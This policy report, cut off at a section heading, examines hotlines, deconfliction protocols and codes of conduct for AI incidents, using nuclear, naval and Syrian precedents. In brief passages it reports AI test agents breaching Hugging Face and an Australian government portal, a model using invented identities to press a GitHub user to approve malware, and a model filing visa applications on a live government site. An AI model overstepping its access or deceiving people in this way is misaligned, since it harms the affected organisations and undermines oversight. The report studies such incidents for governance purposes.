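# Communication and deconfliction channels between frontier AI developers and other actors

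## What these channels are and what they are meant to prevent

Communication and deconfliction channels are standing arrangements through which the companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers"), the organisations whose systems those models interact with, and governments tell one another what has happened, what is under way and who is responsible. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an autonomous AI system moving through its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) could not identify the operator, which could have been criminals, a state or a developer running a test. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hugging Face learned only the following week that the intruders were test agents of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

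An agent here is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to act over many steps. When an agent is found in a system where it should not be, the system's owner may mistake an accident for an attack and call the police or, if the owner is a government, retaliate. The owner may also dismiss a real attack as an accident, which leaves the attacker in the system.

Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes a US working paper from December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which warned that one side can easily see provocation where the other intended none, or mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one. President Kennedy hoped that a direct line to Moscow would prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". Here, misreading means mistaking another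 party's act or silence for something it is not.

### Hotlines, deconfliction protocols and codes of conduct

A hotline is a standing line between named offices for urgent messages. Most of the work comes beforehand, when the two sides settle who may send messages, who answers and what equipment they use. During an event, one side can ask whether the other was responsible and acted intentionally, and the other can answer. Afterwards, they use the line to send corrections and the terms for standing down. The equipment cannot ensure that messages are true or friendly. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit". Leaders have sent threats over it, and a dishonest government could send lies.

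Deconfliction means telling others about an activity, before or during it, so that they don't interfere with it or mistake it for a hostile one. A deconfliction protocol specifies who tells whom, and how much. One example comes from military red teams, which imitate an enemy's hackers on live networks to find weaknesses. Under the US Department of Defense's instruction on its own red teams (DoD, 2024), the teams report their operations so that commanders can distinguish them from "real-world adversarial activities". While a team assesses a live network, only "trusted agents" know what it is doing. These are people in the tested organisation who have signed a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal an operation's start, end or targets without permission. Afterwards, the team reports what it exploited, and the tested organisation resets its network and destroys its lists of the team's internet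 addresses.

The example carries over to AI developers only in part. Inside the department, attackers and defenders answer to one authority, which has approved the test. A developer shares no such authority with the rest of the internet. A notice also covers only the planned test, not what an agent does after escaping its test environment. A confused defender might still learn from the notice whom to call.

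A code of conduct is a set of rules of behaviour that the parties accept, usually without legal force. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, gives a naval precedent, the "rules of the road" for how adversarial navies should treat each other at sea in peacetime. Such rules help each captain predict what the other will do in an encounter, recognise a departure from the rules as a warning, and judge afterwards whether there are grounds for complaint.

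All three instruments are confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary steps that make one party's conduct more predictable to another. Shoker and colleagues see advantages in this loose form because a few parties can start small, without the bargaining a treaty needs, and amend the measure as the technology changes. They also note that parties can easily discard such measures, which is a drawback for anyone who relies on one.

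### Sharing, reporting and response

People who discuss AI incidents often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. Several large developers share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and have done so under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) separates the three terms as follows.

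| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
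| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A hotline belongs mainly in the last column because it works in real time and both sides can speak. A deconfliction notice is closest to information sharing because it comes before anything has gone wrong, but it concerns one particular activity and is useless if it arrives a day late. A code of conduct can set rules for all three columns.

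The Forum has no separate column for incident notification, meaning a prompt message telling a system's owner that a developer's agent has been inside it. The Forum uses "reporting" to mean reporting to a government body, and it lists affected parties only among the actors in a response. The omission is understandable, since the Forum wrote two months before the Hugging Face break-in, but it matters because a developer could report to a regulator on time without notifying the victim.

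The Frontier Model Forum has practical reasons for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if volunteering a finding triggers a legal duty to report or exposes them to penalties and lawsuits. It therefore favors voluntary channels for near misses and odd signals that fall below the threshold for a formal report. It also argues that reporting deadlines should not assume a company has already found the root cause, and that receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum adds that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow definitions of what must be reported, but its concern about deterring voluntary disclosure is still fair.

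### Who misreads whom

Four pairs of parties need channels, and the likely mistakes differ from pair to pair.

- Developer and developer. Here the things most open to misreading are a pause and a jump in capability. When OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 it gave safety as the reason, as Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records. A rival that doubts such an explanation may suspect a technical failure, or private progress that the company wants to hide, and speed up. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds "no common knowledge" of how the major actors would behave once their internal triggers fire. Some companies do plan to warn their peers: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA, the chip company, which also trains models, on notifying other developers of severe hazards through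 its security bulletin. A bulletin, however, does not let the reader ask a question back.

- Developer and affected organisation. A test or an accident looks like an attack. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a real person on GitHub, a platform for software developers, to approve malware. Nothing in the messages themselves would have told that person that a test lay behind them. Attribution can also stay open for months. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported failed hacking attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June, and, as Associated Press relates, it could not confidently link them to OpenAI although they resembled the work of OpenAI's agents.

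- Developer and government. An accident can look like fraud or espionage, and silence like concealment. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model under test failed to load a practice form, found the real one on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications; Anthropic reported this to the government itself. Australia had a different experience. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, an OpenAI agent breached a health statistics portal there in June 2026, OpenAI identified the breach in August, and the government heard of it on 10 September.

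- Government and government. One state may take a company's accident for an operation by the company's home state, or a company's new model for a military advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a brief on signalling that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have motives at odds with those of their home governments, which makes it harder to infer a state's intentions from what its companies do. Shoker and colleagues expect hotlines to help establish "who" or "what" caused an escalation, now that a machine may have acted without an order. They also recall that in February 2023 China's military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, and that researchers offered competing explanations for the refusal.

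### What a notice is worth

How far should a message, or the lack of one, change the victim's mind? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 20% of intrusions are deliberate and the other 80% are accidents, and let a "notice" be a message that claims an accident. Honest developers send a notice after 60% of accidents. Hostile parties send a false one, as cover, after 30% of deliberate acts. Then:

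P(deliberate, given a notice) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.54 ≈ 11%

P(deliberate, given silence) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 30%

The victim began at 20% and ends at 11% or 30%. Few security teams would act differently on such a shift. If notices follow 90% of accidents and only 5% of deliberate acts, the same sum gives about 1% after a notice and 70% after silence, and now the channel can settle what to do. Changing one rate at a time separates the two effects:

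| Notices after accidents | Notices after deliberate acts | Chance of a deliberate act after a notice | Chance of a deliberate act after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 11% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 60% | 5% | 2% | 37% |
| 90% | 5% | 1% | 70% |

A channel is informative only if honest parties use it routinely and hostile parties cannot easily fake its notices. Silence is informative mainly because honest parties would normally have sent a notice, and a notice is believable mainly because it is hard to fake. In the first row, hostile parties send notices as often as honest ones, so the channel carries no information.

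Both conditions are hard to meet. A developer cannot report an accident it has not noticed, and in the Australian case OpenAI did not know of the breach for the first weeks of the silence. Even in the last row, 8 of every 27 silent intrusions are accidents, and a government that treated silence as proof of hostility would be wrong about those 8.

It is hard to rule out that a developer is passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. A log of the agents' actions that matches the victim's own record shows who ran them, but not whether the harm was intended, because a deliberate attacker would have the same log. Evidence of intent therefore has to be something that a liar would be harmed by offering. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or monetary losses if it fails to make good on them. Letting outsiders inspect the evidence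 would be one such signal, since they might find that the incident was deliberate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which applies research on disaster communication to the year's agent incidents, calls for a preserved record and defined terms of independent access to it. But honest developers also risk embarrassment and perhaps legal consequences, and the more an admission harms them, the less routinely they will make it.

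### Questions to ask of any arrangement

Seven questions follow for any hotline, protocol or code, whether companies or governments run it.

- Trigger: which events call for a message? Shoker and colleagues left open which model behaviours count as an "incident", and at the end of November 2026 Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still found companies deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.
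- Speed: how soon must the message go, and how much must the sender know first? OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters in October 2026 that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to hear "as soon as we know". A short first notice with a fuller report to follow would serve both.
- Language: do sender and recipient share a tongue, and do they mean the same thing by "incident", "contained" or "test"? *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* finds no shared vocabulary for failures that cross from one domain to another.
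- Signatories: who has formally accepted the arrangement, and who stands outside it? A framework that one organisation states for itself, as *The Crowd in the Machine* observes, is not yet a standard among the organisations that an incident touches.
- Authentication: how does the recipient know that the message is genuine, and does it reach someone with the authority to act? OpenAI's warning to Australia went by e-mail to a public mailbox. Governments have similar trouble among themselves. IST's *To the Point of Failure* (2022), a study of crisis communication between states, found secure equipment so archaic in many cases that senior leaders text each other on commercial messaging applications, which outsiders can compromise.
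- Confidentiality: who else may see the message, and what may they do with it? A victim may not want its name in public, a developer may fear a lawsuit or the loss of trade secrets, and the public has an interest in hearing of both.
- Take-up: do bodies that did not write the arrangement join it, apply it and answer its messages? *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident reporting and cross-border exercises among the relatively weak areas of readiness, and without exercises nobody knows whether the office at the other end will pick up.

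## Hotlines and rules for encounters at sea, 1963 to 2023

### The line between Washington and Moscow

Six months after the American working paper on accidents and misjudged provocations, US and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on a direct communications link. Each government agreed to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own. EBSCO's encyclopaedia article *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* traces the line to communications difficulties during the Cuban missile crisis, when American staff needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the line was reserved for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation.

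The line carried text between teleprinters, machines that print what an operator types on a similar machine far away. US officials feared that leaders who spoke directly would have to answer at once, through interpreters, and might say something they could not take back. Written messages gave each side time to consult its advisers and a record of the exact words.

The Soviet government wrote in Russian and the US government wrote in English. Each gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed the giver's alphabet, with a year's supply of spare parts. Each leader could therefore choose his words in his own language and have the other's messages translated by people he trusted.

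Encryption also helped to show who had sent a message. Each side prepared the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and handed them to the other side's embassy in its own capital. If a Soviet tape decrypted a message into readable Russian, the message had almost certainly come from Moscow. If the cable failed, operators switched to a radio circuit.

Electrospaces (2012), a specialist blog, places the main American terminal in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, whose staff are responsible for routine tests. Soldiers staffed the American end and civilians the Russian one. The Americans sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets every odd hour. Both used passages from literature and reference books that nobody could mistake for a political message. The tests showed within an hour or two whether a circuit had broken or an operator had left his post.

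The two governments first made serious use of the line on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson, and the two exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Sinai coast, and US carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet or Egyptian commanders could have mistaken the flight for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt's president.

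Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. He wrote that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson's advisers checked the Russian original to make sure it contained the word "military". The line had made the threat clear, but Johnson still had to decide whether to believe it. He moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, and a ceasefire took hold the same day.

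The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 specified some of the events that required a message. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each side was to act in a way that made the other less likely to misinterpret its actions.

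Most of these notices did not need a head of government, so in September 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers opened the following spring and were staffed around the clock. Their officers exchange notices in standard formats, at first mainly about missile launches and later also about inspections and weapons numbers under arms treaties. Routine work keeps the staff in practice and can continue through a political quarrel. In 2023 Russia stopped sending data under New START, the last treaty limiting the two nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches.

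In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to computer intrusions. The two countries' emergency-response teams would exchange technical data about malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would relay questions about incidents, and a telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centers' channel to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. It had already publicly accused Russia of hacking, so the message did little to clear up a misunderstanding.

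### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A hotline between leaders is of little use to two captains whose ships are a few hundred metres apart. According to FAS, in the late 1960s American and Soviet aircraft flew close to one another, ships bumped, and crews on both sides made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and on 25 May 1972 US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. The US Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, shows how the agreement's clauses work in practice.

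The clause on distance requires ships operating near one another to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. A ship watching another must keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it, and ships may not interfere with the other side's formations. The text sets no fixed minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans preferred to leave the judgement to captains.

The clause on simulated attacks forbids crews to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft. They also may not launch objects towards them or shine searchlights into a ship's bridge. Aircraft may not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. These acts are harassment, but they also look like the start of a real attack, so banning them removes a likely cause of panic. The Navy's instruction, which includes later amendments, also covers dangerous use of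 lasers and deliberate interference with communications.

The two navies signal with the International Code of Signals, which gives fixed meanings to short groups of letters and numbers, and with a supplementary table of their own. An officer first sends "YV1" to show that the next group comes from the supplementary table. Officers can send the groups by flag, flashing light, Morse or voice. A Russian officer who receives "UY1", one of the supplementary groups, can look it up without knowing English. The instruction also permits plain spoken English where safety requires it. If ships of a third country are present, the American captain has to consider whether the supplementary signals will confuse them.

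Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile firings. A captain who has read the notice can keep away and has less reason to mistake the firing for an attack. Ships must also signal when submarines are exercising nearby.

After an incident, the two navies communicate through the naval attachés in their embassies. US commanders must promptly send a first report with positions, courses, speeds and the signals exchanged, without waiting to collect documents. A detailed report follows within 15 working days. The instruction states that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests"; the government sends any protest separately. This lets an admiral ask about a dangerous turn without accusing a foreign state.

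Delegations from the two navies meet every year to review the incidents, including alleged American violations. Crews prepare by keeping a written chronology, charts and film. According to the US instruction, video is by far the most convincing evidence, preferably with part of the reporting ship in the foreground to give perspective. Because both ships were present, each side can check the other's account against its own.

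The first yearly review led to the protocol of May 1973, which barred each country's naval ships and military aircraft from making simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. Both governments promised to inform their merchant and fishing crews about the agreement, but the protocol did not require those crews to signal or keep their distance.

The agreement applies only beyond territorial waters, the belt of sea that belongs to a coastal state, and it covers submarines only on the surface. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, another encyclopaedia article, attributes the lack of rules for encounters between submarines to American insistence. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that were passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The two governments disagreed about the right of passage; neither side had misread the other. According to the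 U.S. Naval Institute, they settled the matter by negotiating a common interpretation of the law.

A second agreement, signed in 1989, extended the approach to land and territorial waters. It covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference with operations in areas where both sides have agreed to take special caution, and interference with command networks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff passes information about such incidents to the Russian defence attaché.

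The number of incidents the 1972 agreement prevented is harder to establish. FAS quotes John Lehman, then navy secretary, as saying in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s ...", but he gave no count. Later writers commonly cite more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement. These figures are rough and depend heavily on what each navy chose to record.

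Even exact counts would not show that the agreement caused the fall. Warner and Gorshkov signed it the day before their leaders signed the first treaties limiting nuclear arms, when both governments wanted better relations and might have told their captains to take more care anyway. The ships may also have met less often. In a hypothetical example, if two fleets met 1,000 times in one year and had 100 incidents, then met 400 times in a later year and had 40, the count would fall by 60% but the risk at each meeting would still be 10%. Better reporting would instead raise the count and hide part of any real improvement, because officers record more incidents when they have to prepare evidence for a yearly review.

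*Incident Prevention and Mitigation in the Asia Pacific Littorals* (Ong-Webb, Koh and Miranda, 2017) draws on the naval historian David Winkler to explain why the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement succeeded. Neither navy wanted to lose valuable ships through carelessness, naval officers understood one another's work, and the rules were simple. The two sides also kept publicity low and could hold each other to account at yearly meetings. Neither side had to trust the other government's political aims, but both had to want to avoid collisions. The agreement has no remedy if a captain is ordered to cause one.

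### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

China was not a party to the 1972 agreement. A US–China agreement of January 1998, listed by FAS, set up consultations on safety at sea but did not give the two navies comparable rules for encounters. In late 2013 a Chinese navy ship nearly collided with the American cruiser *Cowpens*. On 22 April 2014, naval chiefs meeting in Qingdao, China, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014) lists the navies of the United States, China, Japan, Russia, Australia, Vietnam and the Philippines among those present.

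The meeting was a session of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular gathering of navies that then had 21 members. The others came from Brunei, Cambodia, Canada, Chile, France, Indonesia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Tonga. According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the code passed by "an overwhelming majority" of the voting members, although accounts often list all 21 as signatories. Adopting the code is voluntary under paragraph 1.4.1, so a navy that approved it is not obliged to use it. Navies that adopt it are invited to inform the symposium's secretariat, and navies outside the symposium may adopt it on the same terms.

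Agreement was possible because the rules were not legally binding. Parmar (2014) recalls that China objected to the word "code" at the 2012 symposium because it seemed to make the rules binding. The final text, which a Japanese blogger reproduced with a translation in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), states more than once that it is not legally binding.

Many of the code's rules resemble those of 1972, but in softer language. Captains should keep a "safe distance", for which the code again gives no figure, taking into account visibility, traffic, weather, crew training and their understanding of the other ship's intentions. The code's list of "actions the prudent commander might generally avoid" includes simulated attacks, shining searchlights on the bridge, dangerous use of lasers and aerobatics near ships. National authorities should broadcast warnings of dangerous activities, but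 the code does not require them to do so three to five days ahead. It provides no attaché channel and no yearly review of incidents between the two navies. Paragraph 1.6.1 leaves disputes to the states rather than the symposium.

Radio is the preferred means of communication, and officers speak English unless they agree on another language. They make the first call on VHF channel 16, the maritime calling frequency, and then move to a working channel. They name the recipient and the sender, give the message, and end with "over" if they expect an answer. Officers who don't know the other ship's name call "unknown station" and add enough detail, such as its position and course, for its crew to recognise themselves.

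Officers should take the text from a list of standard signals where possible. In one example, an officer warns the other ship that an order will follow, sends "turn port 270", and repeats the text to give the receiving crew time to decode it. If no signal fits, the officer sends "DESIG" to show that the next words are ordinary speech. Ships can still use flags and lights. A captain whose English is poor can therefore follow most of an exchange from the signal list, though the spoken parts of the system favour navies that train in English.

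Captains may also "elect to deconflict movement and operations" by exchanging positions and intentions after the first contact. The code explicitly makes this voluntary, so refusing to answer doesn't breach it. Navies probably wouldn't have accepted the code otherwise, since a warship's next movement may be secret.

The code applies to warships, naval auxiliaries (supply and support ships under military control), submarines and naval aircraft, including drones. Paragraph 1.3.3 counts submarines as naval ships, although Ong-Webb and colleagues list them among the code's exclusions. The code offers little guidance on submerged encounters beyond suggesting that surface ships display signals when they exercise with submarines. It covers only unplanned meetings. Units that meet by arrangement should follow procedures agreed between their national commands.

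It is less clear where the code applies. A Pentagon spokesman told Marine Link that it holds regardless of territorial claims, while regional analysts pointed out that China is ambiguous about which waters it claims around the South China Sea islands. Ton (2017), in *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, counts this unclear geographical scope among the code's main weaknesses.

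Navies put the code into practice. American and Japanese ships rehearsed it within two months of the vote, as did Chinese and Indonesian ships. In early 2015 the American *Fort Worth* used it when it met a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea. According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Admiral Michelle Howard, then the US Navy's second-ranking officer, called the code a success and said the two navies had agreed beforehand to use it if they met. Such accounts come mostly from officers with an interest in the code's success, and describe encounters in which both captains wanted to be polite. In September 2018, after both navies had accepted the code, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a disputed reef. The US Navy called the manoeuvre unsafe.

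### Coast guards and maritime militias

Most of the dangerous encounters in these waters were not between two navies. In March 2009 two Chinese fishing vessels, two law-enforcement vessels and a navy intelligence ship harassed the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, off Hainan Island. In May 2014, weeks after the Qingdao vote, China placed an oil rig in waters that Vietnam also claims, and Chinese vessels rammed Vietnamese boats and fired water cannon at them. Zlomek's *The Siren’s Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* (2021) notes that coast guard vessels took part in most incidents between China and its neighbours. No coast guard was represented when the navies negotiated the code, and most of the countries concerned, including China, regarded their coast guards as law-enforcement agencies that the code didn't cover.

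Maritime militia crews work on fishing boats and can act on the state's behalf, so a naval officer may not know whether a boat is fishing or taking part in an operation. Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery of US Pacific Command told reporters in 2016 that the highest risk came from non-military vessels with poor communications equipment. A code that depends on radio and a signal list is of little use with a crew that has neither, and a militia crew can pretend not to understand.

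Several governments sought rules that would cover coast guards too. The US Navy proposed in August 2015 that the code should include China's coast guard, and the next month Obama and President Xi Jinping committed their coast guards to pursue rules of their own. The Diplomat's *US Wants Expanded Naval Protocol Amid China’s South China Sea Assertiveness* (2016) reported that the United States was still pressing for an extension in February 2016. In March, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to explore Singapore's proposal to bring in coast guards, and in May the Philippines proposed adding "other maritime forces" as well. ASEAN and China adopted a joint statement in September 2016 on using the code in the South China Sea, but only for their navies. The United States and China still had no rules for their coast guards when Zlomek wrote in 2021.

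There are practical reasons for this. Ong-Webb and colleagues point out that coast guards often have to approach and stop other vessels, whereas the code encourages ships to keep apart. Domestic law governs much of what a coast guard does, and several agencies in the region were new and still absorbing older services. Officials from some of these agencies told the researchers that the navies' code did not suit their work and suggested that coast guards write their own.

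Zlomek, an American coast guard captain, finds these reasons inadequate in China's case. In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed separate Rules of Behavior for encounters at sea and in the air. These rules are also voluntary, but they cover "military vessels", a wider term than "naval ships". In 2018 China placed its coast guard under the Central Military Commission, which commands its armed forces. Zlomek concludes that both coast guards now fall within the existing rules and that Beijing could apply them without a new agreement. Since it had not done so, he suspects that Chinese leaders see an advantage in being unpredictable. This is one American officer's inference, but it explains the delay better than a lack of suitable wording does. *Western Pacific Coast Guard Forum and CUES for Coast Guards* (2017), a post on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, raises a related objection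 to the whole project: many of the recent incidents were apparently orchestrated to intimidate, and so were not "unplanned".

The events of 2023 fit that objection. In August a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at Philippine boats taking supplies to an outpost at Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef. The two foreign ministries had set up a maritime hotline that January, but the Philippine side said it could not reach its Chinese counterpart for several hours during the incident. In October the two governments blamed each other for two collisions near the same reef, one between a Chinese coast guard ship and a Philippine supply boat, and the other between a Chinese militia vessel and a Philippine coast guard ship.

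Some coast guards have chosen to use the code. The US Coast Guard follows it when operating under the Indo-Pacific Command, and in 2021 Zlomek knew of no other coast guard that did. American and Vietnamese crews practised it together in July 2024 (Murphy, 2024, *USCGC Waesche, Vietnam Coast Guard conduct CUES exercise*). The two services were already on good terms, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a hostile coast guard would do.

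### The US–Russian line over Syria

On 30 September 2015 a Russian general went to the US embassy in Baghdad and announced that Russian aircraft would begin bombing in Syria within the hour. He asked the Americans to keep their aircraft out of the way. The United States was already bombing the Islamic State group there and refused to stop. The two air forces were now flying in the same small, crowded airspace while supporting different sides in the war. Relations were poor after Russia seized Crimea the year before, and US law restricted military cooperation with Moscow.

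The American and Russian defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety on 20 October 2015. They did not publish the text, but the Pentagon described its main points. Aircrews had to behave professionally and use agreed radio frequencies, with a telephone line on the ground as a backup. The memorandum did not create zones of cooperation or provide for sharing intelligence or targets. The telephone line connected the American air operations centre in Qatar with the Russian base at Hmeimim in Syria. Officers at each end spoke regularly, with interpreters, about where and when aircraft would fly.

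Such a channel can work between parties that distrust each other because officers have to disclose only what the other side needs to avoid a collision, and the other side can soon check much of it on radar. They don't have to explain why their government is in Syria or defend its policy. Daily calls also let each side learn whether the other's notices are accurate. That kind of record was harder to build on the hotline between leaders, where months could pass without a real message.

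The line failed seriously on 17 September 2016, when coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers near the city of Deir ez-Zor, having mistaken them for Islamic State fighters. According to the US military's investigation, American officers had given the Russians the wrong location for the planned strikes, which denied the Russians a chance to warn them. When a Russian officer telephoned during the attack, his usual American contact was away from the desk, and the Russian chose to wait for him. During the 27-minute delay, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. The bombing stopped soon after the message got through. The line was authenticated and staffed, but communication had depended on one man, and nobody had made clear that whoever answered could take an urgent message.

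Another weakness appeared in February 2018, when several hundred fighters attacked a post near Deir ez-Zor where American soldiers were working with Syrian allies. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers were not their people. US aircraft then struck, and Russian mercenaries were among the dead. The Russians may have lied, not known about the mercenaries, or meant only that the attackers were not regular soldiers. Whatever the reason, their reply let both governments treat the clash as something other than a battle between their armies.

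Moscow also used the channel to show displeasure. In April 2017 it announced that it was suspending the memorandum after the United States attacked a Syrian airbase, although American officers had used the line to warn the Russians there before the missiles arrived. It announced another suspension in June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian aircraft. Contacts resumed because both air forces still needed to avoid each other. In July 2023, with the line still open, Russian fighters repeatedly harassed American drones over Syria and damaged at least one with a flare. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreed procedures. As at sea, the channel helped only when pilots wanted to avoid a collision.

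### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. In three well-known crises, American officials tried to reach Chinese leaders or officers and got no prompt reply.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade; Washington called it a mistake | President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin | Jiang took no call for about a week |
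| 2001 | A US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan; the Chinese pilot died | The US ambassador and military commanders tried to reach Chinese officials | No reply for hours; China held the American crew for 11 days |
| 2023 | A US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart | China's defence ministry declined the call |

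One explanation is that the lines were badly designed for a crisis. A caller on the Defense Telephone Link has to give 48 hours' notice, so the link can't be used in the first hours after an incident. By the time the call takes place, both governments will have made public statements that they may find hard to withdraw. Chinese officers also have less freedom to speak than American officers. An officer who receives an urgent call may need approval from the party leadership before saying anything, and the leaders may still be trying to find out what happened. Kurt Campbell, an American official responsible for Asia policy, said in 2021 that the hotline had on occasion rung for hours in an empty room.

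The other explanation is that Beijing chose silence as a signal. Refusing a call shows anger and denies the American side a chance to look responsible after an act that China condemns. Over the longer term, it may also discourage American surveillance near China's coast. Chinese officials have objected that safety arrangements make this surveillance less risky and so encourage more of it. On this view, American commanders who can't be sure of reaching anyone may stay farther away. Zlomek explains the lack of coast guard rules in a similar way.

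The three cases don't support the two explanations equally. In 2001 the Defense Telephone Link did not yet exist, and confusion in Beijing could account for the first hours of silence, but hardly for the whole detention. In 1999 a line between the presidents was available, but Jiang did not use it while protesters surrounded the US embassy in Beijing. The 2023 case is the clearest because China's defence ministry gave its reason publicly, saying that the shooting-down of the balloon had not created the "proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The two ministries had also already tried to fix part of the design by adding an annex on crisis notification to their arrangements in 2015.

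The same channels carried calls when Beijing wanted them to. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Staff arranged both calls in advance, and neither followed a recent death or the loss of an aircraft. The calls suggest that the equipment and interpreters were adequate for reassurance, but they don't show that the channel would have worked within an hour.

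Letting a duty officer accept a first notice without replying would solve much of the design problem, and so would ending the 48-hour rule. Neither would help if leaders had decided not to answer. Washington also cannot safely treat such a silence as a sign of guilt, since Beijing has been silent after an American bombing, a collision and the loss of its own balloon. After the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks, including those on safety at sea. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume them, and on 21 December the two countries' top officers spoke by video for the first time in more than a year.

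## Proposals to adapt them to AI, 2016 to 2025

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016, modelled teams racing to build the same technology and found that they can take more risk when they know more about one another's capability. If the result applies to AI developers, a channel between them could make them less careful. The hotlines and naval agreements, by contrast, rested on the idea that rivals are safer when each knows more about what the other is doing.

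### How knowledge of a rival can add danger

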